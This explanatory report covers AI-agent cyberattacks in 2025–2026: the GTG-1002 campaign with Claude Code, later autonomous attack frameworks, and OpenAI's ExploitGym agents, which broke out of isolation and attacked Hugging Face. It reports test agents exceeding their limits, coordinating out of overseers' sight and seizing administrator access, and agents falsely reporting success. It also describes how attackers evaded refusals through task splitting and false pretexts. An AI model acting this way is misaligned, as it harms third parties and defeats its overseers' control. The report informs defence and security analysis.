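Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace does not remove copies elsewhere. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, collected credentials from developers' machines and build pipelines. Li and colleagues report that it reached more than 1.7 million installations, but they also list inflated popularity figures among the attackers' methods, so it may have had fewer real users. The hosting platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained on other sites and on the machines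 where it had been installed, and the skill format has no way to recall them.

Marketplace checks also miss skills that spread outside marketplaces. Engineers at Transurban find skills in public repositories and copy them between internal projects. Yang and colleagues report that such files rarely go through the checks the company applies to libraries. A company can close this gap by keeping examined skills in one internal store, with their libraries locked, and allowing agents to load skills only from there. Someone still has to read the instructions as carefully as the scripts and refuse skills that depend on outside pages, which their authors can change at any time.

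## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: Claude Code under human direction

In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code to attack about thirty companies and government agencies in several countries. They ran the agents themselves, through their own accounts with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main source on the case, calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese state-sponsored. The agents did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

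Most of the attempts failed. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), as many as four succeeded, and some of those yielded sensitive data. Anthropic named no victims, but said the hackers had not breached the US government. It based its attribution on the hackers' infrastructure, their choice of targets and their habits, such as keeping Chinese office hours, taking lunch breaks and observing a Chinese public holiday. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of using cybersecurity to smear China.

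### Who did what

The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, in which Claude divided each attack into tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude. Those instances used ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework kept track of progress, so an attack could continue over several days. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this framework and that building it was the hardest part.

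| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered each target and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an attack, then used it (1–4 hours) | Approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
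| Taking data | Searched a database and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Used the records to hand work to one another |

In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic estimates that each attack had perhaps four to six critical decision points. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points the operator might tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure of a result.

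Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on who controlled the theft of data. The 2025 report lists downloading the results as one of the agent's tasks, done before the operator's review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a person directing the final download to the attackers' machine. The two passages may refer to different victims or to different copies of the data.

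### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic says that the agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It cites the pace of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no formula and doesn't define a unit of work. Its accounts also differ on what the percentage measures. The full report puts the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", while the shorter post applies the agents' percentage to the campaign as a whole. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in written testimony in December 2025 that the figure was a share of the campaign's tasks, and that in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

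The agents' share of the work depends on how it is measured. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, the agents' share of the working time was between 86 and 99 percent. Their share of requests would be close to 100 percent, because people can't send several requests a second. Counting the labour of building the framework would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot.

The pace shows that nobody typed each request, but an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so the pace doesn't show how much the model contributed compared with the scanners and the framework's own code. Anthropic at first overstated the pace in its shorter post, which it corrected a day after publication from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The agents took in far more data than they wrote out, which is better evidence of the model's role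 because it suggests that they were analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to the operators.

Even an exact figure for the agent's share of the actions would not measure how much of the decision-making it did. Suppose an agent takes 995 actions against a company while its operator makes five decisions. The operator accounts for only half a percent of the 1,000 steps but could have stopped the attack at any of those five.

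The agents also made choices that nobody reviewed in advance, such as which services to probe and which stolen passwords to try where. An operator who spends ten minutes on four hours of work depends heavily on the agent's summary of it. The operators kept control over whether to attack and what to take, but had much less control over how the agents carried out the attacks.

Anthropic called this a large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that it was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic. The phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", from the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), fits the evidence better. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. If that is right, it is more useful to defenders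 than the percentage because it indicates how many more attacks a group of the same size could run.

### How ordinary tasks hid the attack

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the attackers had to disguise theirs. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and their framework gave each instance of Claude only a small piece of the work. Scanning a server for flaws or checking whether a password works is routine in an authorised test but a crime without the owner's consent. An instance that received only the technical task could not check whether the owner had consented.

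Anthropic's safeguards had a similar difficulty because the attackers spread the tasks over many accounts. Each task looked harmless on its own, and investigators saw the pattern only when they put the tasks together. The computer-use agents that Ding and colleagues tested had the same weakness when given a job in small steps.

Some of the tasks are harder to explain this way. The agents created a hidden account for later access and sorted stolen records by their value as intelligence, which few companies would want from a security test. Anthropic doesn't explain how the attackers made those requests look ordinary. The false story about security testing may have mattered more at that stage than splitting up the tasks.

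### False reports of success

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work, access to systems it had not entered, and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators therefore had to check every result, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic doesn't say how often the reports were false, so it is unclear how large an obstacle this was. Some errors are easy to catch. A program can try a password, and the attackers' framework included a tool that confirmed whether an attack on a flaw had worked. But someone usually has to know more about the target to notice that a supposedly secret document is public.

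Unchecked errors do more damage in a long operation, because the agents build on earlier results. For example, if each stage's report had a 90 percent chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, all five reports in a five-stage operation would be correct only 59 percent of the time. An agent that wrongly believed it had entered a system could spend hours planning its next steps there.

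The operators' reviews thus served to catch mistakes as well as to give permission. Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points because the models still asked for approval before going further. But this doesn't show that the agents couldn't have continued alone, since the attackers may have designed the framework to stop there. More reliable models would reduce the need to check results, but a state might still want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign government, because discovery could have political consequences.

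### Orchestration and the number of techniques

Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with other misuse of Claude. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's actions with entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm.

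GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but the number of techniques it used, 30, was not unusual. The median actor used 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many as GTG-1002, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration, the way its framework linked the stages of the attack and let the agents act on what they found. Most of the other actors used Claude to prepare attacks. Sixty-nine percent had it help develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 actors (6.5 percent) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. GTG-1002's agents did this with keys they had collected, and changed their approach when they met unexpected systems.

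The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrower than the size of the dataset suggests. Anthropic designed the score, gave extra points for the use of coding agents, and selected accounts about which it had enough detail. In this dataset, the number of techniques is a poor guide to risk as Anthropic measures it. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the argument about its effect depends on a close reading of one campaign.

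MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists familiar methods, including network scanning and the use of stolen accounts. Defenders who recorded the same methods during an intrusion could not tell from the list that an agent was at work. The catalogue entry takes its techniques from Anthropic's own report, so it does not independently confirm the campaign.

### What outside researchers could not check

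Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can search for. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn points out that Anthropic didn't identify the attackers' tools or the stolen information, so outsiders could verify very little. BleepingComputer says its requests for technical details went unanswered, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

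Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others it has agreements with, and didn't want to make them public. This leaves everyone else unable to look for the attackers or test Anthropic's claims. But a month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for a similar group, which it believed was linked to China and used language models.

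Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Graham and the 2026 analysis added some detail about the operation, but neither gave an error rate or a count of interventions.

Critics also complained that Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at its rival Meta, accused the company of scaring people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Meta published such models, so he had an interest too. Anthropic used the case to support its policies. Graham cited it when he urged Congress to keep advanced chips from China, and in the report Anthropic encourages security teams to adopt AI. Anthropic also admits there that the attackers deceived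 Claude and that Claude invented results, but describing a product that does the work of ten hackers can still advertise it.

Anthropic's basic claim that a group used Claude Code to break into real organisations is probably true. The company notified victims and worked with the authorities, who could have contradicted a false account. How autonomously Claude Code acted is much less certain, because only Anthropic and the attackers have the records needed to measure it.

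Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would more naturally use a private model, and suspected that this one chose Claude because it wanted publicity. But the group went to considerable trouble to hide its activity from Anthropic, which counts against her theory. Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers used an American model because it was among the best available.

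### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic could observe the campaign because the agents depended on its models, so its servers received requests and results from attacks on many organisations. Each victim could see only what happened on its own network.

Automated systems flagged the activity and prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. This response was slow compared with the agents, which could go from a first scan to a foothold in a few hours. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to look for vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately, but defenders make the same request every day, so most of the users flagged would be legitimate.

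Anthropic now handles such dual-use requests partly by checking who is asking. Guru and colleagues report that defenders can apply to a verification programme for riskier work, and that safeguards on the most capable models block prohibited requests, such as those for mass data theft, as they arrive. These blocks should stop openly harmful steps sooner, but they can't solve the problem of task splitting on their own, because each request may look harmless when judged separately. Anthropic is therefore also developing ways to detect autonomous operations that run over many steps.

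Intruders can still have access to a victim's systems after a ban stops their agents. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. The victims still had to find the hidden accounts and replace the stolen passwords, so notifying them was as important as the bans.

Attackers have continued to use Claude despite the risk of detection. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported its use in a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. But Anthropic can monitor only its own service, so it cannot ban attackers who run an openly available model on their own hardware.

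## Attack agents of 2026 that ran with less supervision

In 2026, some attackers left their agents alone for longer than the GTG-1002 operators, who had stopped to approve break-ins and thefts. Three such cases became public between September and November. An intruder set up agents inside a victim's cloud and let them collect passwords and keys for several hours. An operator checked in occasionally while an agent attacked a telecommunications company for more than two weeks. A third system could turn a newly released software patch into an attack without anyone's approval. People still built all three systems and decided what they were for.

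### Six hours in a victim's cloud

Google published the first case in September, in a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, Mandiant investigated an intruder, probably after money, who had taken over an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter. The intruder used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign against other organisations. The campaign collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

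The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose and changed network addresses, all without an operator. Accounts differ on who made the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes it to the agents, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke in first and put the agents together afterwards. The second account is more detailed and fits Help Net Security's, so a person probably made the first break-in.

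The six hours therefore seem to leave out the break-in. They may also leave out much of the preparation, because the agents followed playbooks the attacker had configured beforehand. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw nothing new in the techniques and thought the campaign mattered for its speed and independence. Defenders also can't tell from "thousands of credentials" how many still worked or how many organisations they belonged to.

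The agents had the permissions of a stolen cloud account, and their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. The organisations that lost credentials had no way to restrict the agents, but the owner of the cloud account could have limited which outside systems its machines could contact and investigated when they started scanning other organisations' systems.

In the same report, Google described a server that held a system called Recon, with instruction files for agents and OpenClaw folders. Soon after Google detected it, the server became a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets. This discovery was separate from the six-hour campaign, so the figure does not show how many secrets that campaign stole.

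### Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs, a non-profit group that analyses malware, published the second case on 8 November and named it Operation Snowball. The group had found an attacker's working directory during a routine search for unprotected folders on the internet. It held more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions, along with reports the agent had written. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the targets were a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems ran on the provider's infrastructure.

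The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, in a custom framework. A prompt of about 78,000 characters was meant to stop the model from refusing, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. By comparison, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that reached it in the Nx attack.

The operator wrote little, sometimes telling the agent only to continue or stop. In other messages, the operator chose the part of the network to attack, put three internal machines off-limits, or asked about flaws on the agent's list. Malbear founder Anna Pham said in an interview relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, in *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, that the operator mainly reviewed progress and chose the next goal. The operator thus kept control of the targets but apparently didn't approve individual break-ins. Pham stressed that the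 agent had not gone rogue, since it did what the operator had set it up to do.

The agent entered the provider's network through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two older flaws with public identifiers from 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked it, the agent found another approach without asking the operator. A script would have stopped when blocked, and a human intruder might have taken the blocks as a warning to leave.

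Malbear's evidence for what the agent achieved is of two kinds.

| What the agent is said to have done | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Extracted dozens of sets of credentials, and private keys | Session transcripts |
| Extracted a healthcare organisation's directory of accounts | Session transcripts |
| Reached subscribers' billing records | The agent's own report |
| Reached millions of patient records | The agent's own report |
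| Found about 80 backups of a system that monitors the provider's customers | The agent's own report |

A transcript can include the output of the agent's tools, while a report contains the model's interpretation of that output. Claude told the GTG-1002 operators it had access that it didn't have, and a different model working for another attacker could make the same mistake. This agent also had an incentive to exaggerate. Știrile ProTV reports that it treated the campaign as a game and awarded itself points for each system it entered, reaching 3,725 points by the time Pham found it.

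The claim about patient records is the most alarming and one of the least certain. According to *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*, an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, the millions of records include vaccination and appointment records, so the number of patients could be much lower. Știrile ProTV reports the access as fact, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear's post doesn't say whether anyone checked these claims with a victim, how much data left the network, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

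Amar Ujala also reports that the US agency CISA added the Cisco flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities on 10 November. The listing supports the account of how the agent got in, but not the claims about what it found. The safeguards that failed were ordinary. The provider had not installed the fix, and if the agent's report is right, the hospital database still had its default password.

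### exploit_agent and Google's "first"

In the September report, Google wrote that it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets". In November it announced that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes another exposed server, which held a framework called exploit_agent connected to several language models. When the makers of a popular web application announce a patch, the framework compares the code before and after the patch and looks for the flaw it repairs. It then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and runs it.

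Google's two statements can both be true, partly because the September report covered the second quarter and the November finding came from the third. They also differ in how much of an attack they cover. A fully autonomous pipeline would presumably carry out the whole attack, so the six-hour campaign didn't count because a person had broken in and set up the agents. The November claim covers only the steps from finding a flaw to using it.

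Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, described in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* the first case Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate three steps: finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to break into organisations. In May, Google had reported an attacker who used AI to help with the first two steps, but in the new case nobody had to decide to launch the attack.

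The software's makers had already found and fixed each flaw that exploit_agent "discovered", and the agent worked backwards from their fix. NDTV notes that this is different from finding a flaw nobody knows about. A site that had installed the patch would have been safe from an attack on that flaw.

Google also didn't show that the framework's exploits led to any particular theft. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to websites after a break-in. The operator could have stolen the data with those scripts or with exploits written by hand. A configuration file included a comment describing exploit_agent as a pilot, which suggests that the operator was still testing it. Vanderlee's description implies that some attacks succeeded, but Google hasn't said how many organisations the operator broke into, or named any.

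An agent can also run exploits automatically without having any that work. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online after patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out on 21 October. Google attributes such failures to language models. An attacker can tolerate many of them because failed attempts use few resources and the framework can move on to the next site. Without a success rate, nobody can tell how dangerous exploit_agent was in practice.

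Some headlines went further than Google's evidence. Google limited its claim of autonomy to discovery and exploitation, but TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, omits that limit. Google's "first" means the first case that Google identified. CloudSEK, a security company, describes a fleet of agents that carried out whole intrusions unattended after an operator assigned them tasks by chat message. CloudSEK based this account on files from an exposed server and ran none of the attacker's code, so the account is better evidence of how the operator set up the system than of how well the system worked.

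### Testing tools in attackers' hands

An attacker doesn't need to build a framework. Several open-source projects now use groups of agents for penetration testing, in which security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. One of these projects, PentAGI, supplies much of the structure that the GTG-1002 attackers had to build themselves.

Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack* describes CAIRN, another of these frameworks, whose agents observe a system, assess what they know, choose an action, carry it out and use the result to choose the next one. Such frameworks can find fairly simple flaws and write code to exploit them. Like the GTG-1002 agents, they can't determine whether the system's owner has agreed to the test.

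Attackers have used at least three of these tools. TechRadar reports that Google confirmed the use of CAIRN and PentAGI against live targets. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other fields. The evidence of harm varies. One attacker ran a customised PentAGI against organisations in Asia from late August to early October, but Google describes only reconnaissance and scanning for weaknesses there.

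Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. In most of the cyber operations described, agents carried out or coordinated attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed the data theft. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse, so they are weak evidence of how common such agents are among attackers in general.

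In GTG-20006, the Russian-aligned espionage campaign mentioned in the previous section, the operators had agents register domains, send deceptive emails and watch for victims who responded. People mainly stepped in to revise the skill files the agents followed. They supervised other parts of the campaign more closely, directing Claude as it ran commands inside victims' networks.

Another case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that agents did nearly all of this work, but it doesn't explain how it measured their share, just as it didn't for the 80 to 90 percent figure in the GTG-1002 case.

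Removing the frameworks from public sites would take them away from legitimate testers, and attackers could keep their copies. Model providers are better placed to intervene by checking who wants to run such tests, as Anthropic now does for riskier work. But an attacker using someone else's account may pass the check as that person.

### An agent that uses other people's models

Symantec, a security company, found an agent built to avoid both paying for a model and the risk of being banned. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the agent searches the internet for language models that their owners have left open and uses them to plan its next steps. If an owner notices, the attacker can switch to another model.

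Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a system set up to attract attackers so researchers can watch them, which imitated an unprotected AI service. An agent has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, so when this agent chose the honeypot in the summer of 2026, Symantec received its full instructions. They listed about 74 tools, including ones for scanning, breaking into websites, stealing credentials and managing infected machines, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

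The 100,000 figure is a limit that the attacker wrote down, and the honeypot didn't run any of the attacker's tools. Symantec therefore showed what the attacker intended the agent to do, but not that it had completed an attack or could keep going for that long. The 127,000 outside requests that the honeypot recorded don't measure this agent's activity either, because they include requests from everyone who contacted it.

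Criminals also steal and resell access to models. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run models. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (units of model text). Anthropic found that an attacker in one ShinyHunters case used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

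This weakens the provider's position. The requests still pass through its servers, but under a legitimate customer's name, and cutting off the account interrupts that customer's business. The customer can help by setting a spending limit on each key and replacing any key whose use suddenly rises. A spending limit would not protect people who run a model on their own machines, so they have to make sure strangers can't reach it.

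### The Bissa scanner

Attackers can also compromise hundreds of organisations with the help of an agent that does not carry out the attacks itself. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) described a server with more than 13,000 files from such an operation. The Bissa scanner, an ordinary attack program, tried to exploit a known flaw in web software on millions of systems, and its logs recorded more than 900 confirmed compromises.

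The operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, find out why it missed targets, review test results and document the project. OpenClaw ran on the same server, connected to a chat service and a Claude model. The operator used both agents in daily work, but the scanner delivered the attacks and sent the operator a line of text for each success. The operator then chose which victims to focus on, mostly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail.

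An agent that improves a scanner can do a great deal of harm while making very few decisions about victims. The operation archived over 30,000 differently named files of passwords and keys between 10 and 21 April. It is unclear how much of this the agents made possible, since the operator's storage dated back to September 2025 and the scanner might have worked nearly as well without the agents. The DFIR Report also couldn't establish how the operator got into two of the three companies whose data it examined most closely, so the scanner may not account for everything on the server.

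Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, describes an intermediate case in which a Chinese-speaking group that attacked web servers for money used agents to refine exploits, solve problems as they arose and automate work after a break-in. Cisco Talos calls this "semi-autonomous". It is unclear from that label whether the agents waited for a person before they acted on a victim's machine, which is what a defender would most want to know.

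It may make little difference to a victim whether an agent or a fixed program carried out the attack. The DFIR Report recommends installing patches quickly, moving production passwords out of plain files, giving each key as little access as possible, and controlling which outside systems an application can contact. These measures would have helped against either kind of attack.

### How fast the attacks were

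GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet, documented another large campaign in August 2026. An attacker used hundreds of agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printing. TechRadar reports that the campaign began four days after the flaws became public. GreyNoise counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries, according to NDTV. The attacker ran OpenAI's Codex framework with a DeepSeek model, so OpenAI probably never received the requests and could not block them.

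This campaign produced the most striking figures for speed, but the published times measure quite different things.

| Campaign | Time | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft from a victim's cloud | Under 6 hours | Planning, building and running the campaign, after the first break-in |
| PaperCut, preparation | Just under 4 hours | From an empty workspace to control of a first victim's server |
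| PaperCut, launch | 26 seconds | Break-ins at 11 or more organisations |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, one victim | About 3 hours | From one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud |

The 26 seconds are probably a poor measure of how quickly an agent reasons. The attacker already had a working exploit and a list of targets, and an ordinary program such as the Bissa scanner can run through a list very quickly. The four hours of preparation are more informative because they cover work that used to need a specialist, but nobody has published a comparison with a skilled person who started from the same public information.

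The time between a patch's release and the first attack is important for defenders. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in Information Age that a patch is public as soon as it is released but "only protects you once you've installed it". A framework like exploit_agent could shorten the time to the first attack by reading every patch as soon as it comes out. A company that installs updates once a month would then be exposed for longer, even if the exploits were no better.

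Google's wider figures fit a faster pace but don't show what caused it. NDTV reports that disclosures and exploits of vulnerabilities nearly doubled between January and August 2026. It also reports that exploits of previously unknown flaws reached 22 in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, as in the Mandiant and GitHub projects described earlier, so disclosures would have risen even if no attacker had used an agent.

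### Noise and detection

Google wrote in November that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that quickly tries many approaches leaves more failed attempts in the logs than a patient intruder, and known frameworks leave recognisable marks in their traffic and code. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found, in the Unit 42 report *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

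Most of what investigators know about these attackers comes from careless operators. Snowball, exploit_agent, Recon, Bissa and CloudSEK's case all came to light through servers that the operators had left open. Operators who expose their own files probably make other mistakes too, and more careful ones would be missing from the sample, so these cases may exaggerate how noisy agents are.

GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that attackers could, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can write new rules to detect them. An agent's behaviour is harder to disguise than its files, because an agent that steals credentials has to access them however often it rewrites its code.

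Noisy attacks also help defenders only if somebody responds. In Operation Snowball, security software blocked some of the agent's steps, but the campaign continued for more than two weeks and was discovered through the attacker's open folder. A blocked attempt inside a network should lead to an investigation of the account and machine it came from. An agent may try again within minutes, so it is probably better to disconnect machines that hold sensitive data before investigating.

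### Who benefits from the story

Most of the organisations that reported these cases sell protection against them. Google used its November findings to promote a defence product that combines several of its own AI tools. NDTV quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying defenders will have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Unit 42 and Symantec belong to companies that sell security products, and Anthropic, which supplied the model used in several attacks, also sells it to defenders. Malbear is a non-profit, so it lacks the most obvious commercial interest, but that doesn't make the agent's claims about patient records any more reliable.

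Some of the language about these attacks has also been stronger than the evidence. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. In September, ITPro quoted Hultquist as saying that "we can assume" all attackers use AI in some capacity, which is a working assumption rather than a measurement. By November, Google was calling the change a paradigm shift. The underlying findings are more careful, and some don't help sales, such as the September denial and the finding that these frameworks are easier to catch. The FBI, which has no product to sell, has also warned about ARTEX.

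Hultquist also said that attackers are still exploiting known vulnerabilities, but faster and on a larger scale. This is well supported, and it makes prompt patching the first priority. His case for defensive agents is strongest for patching, because a large company may not be able to test and install hundreds of updates by hand within four days. But an agent that installs updates quickly may install a poisoned release. A company that exempts urgent security fixes from a waiting period such as pnpm's should therefore check each fix against the software maker's own announcement and test it on an isolated machine before installing it.

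## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had started the agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

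### The assigned test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit for it. To prove that the exploit works, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that should be reachable only by breaking in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the specified vulnerability and warned agents that any other route would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

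OpenAI explains in its own technical report, published the same day in August, that it ran the test without its public products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

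Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, which make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents work for days, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the others. Very persistent agents thus had a lot of time to look for a way around tasks they couldn't complete.

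### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, so it tried to break into the package store to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

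On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept going until their activity overloaded the store on 4 July. OpenAI then took the store offline, replaced it, blocked the flaws it knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again within minutes of midnight that night.

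Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The responders had treated the June break-in as the result of a software flaw and fixed the flaw. But they restarted the test with a model that had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board, and that model soon found other flaws.

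### From a message board to Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the package store asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had written over a thousand messages. By 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget, took over the first agent's notes and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents.

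Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. One volunteered for an experiment that others had warned might crash it permanently. It never reported back, and its record ends just after the experiment began.

The agents escaped containment by exploiting flaws in the package store and using it to reach the internet. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return private data. Another agent ran its own commands on those servers that afternoon, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

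Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to take part. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of these quickly joined in. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but nobody has explained what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

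### What the agents took and changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later established that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its investigation, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym.

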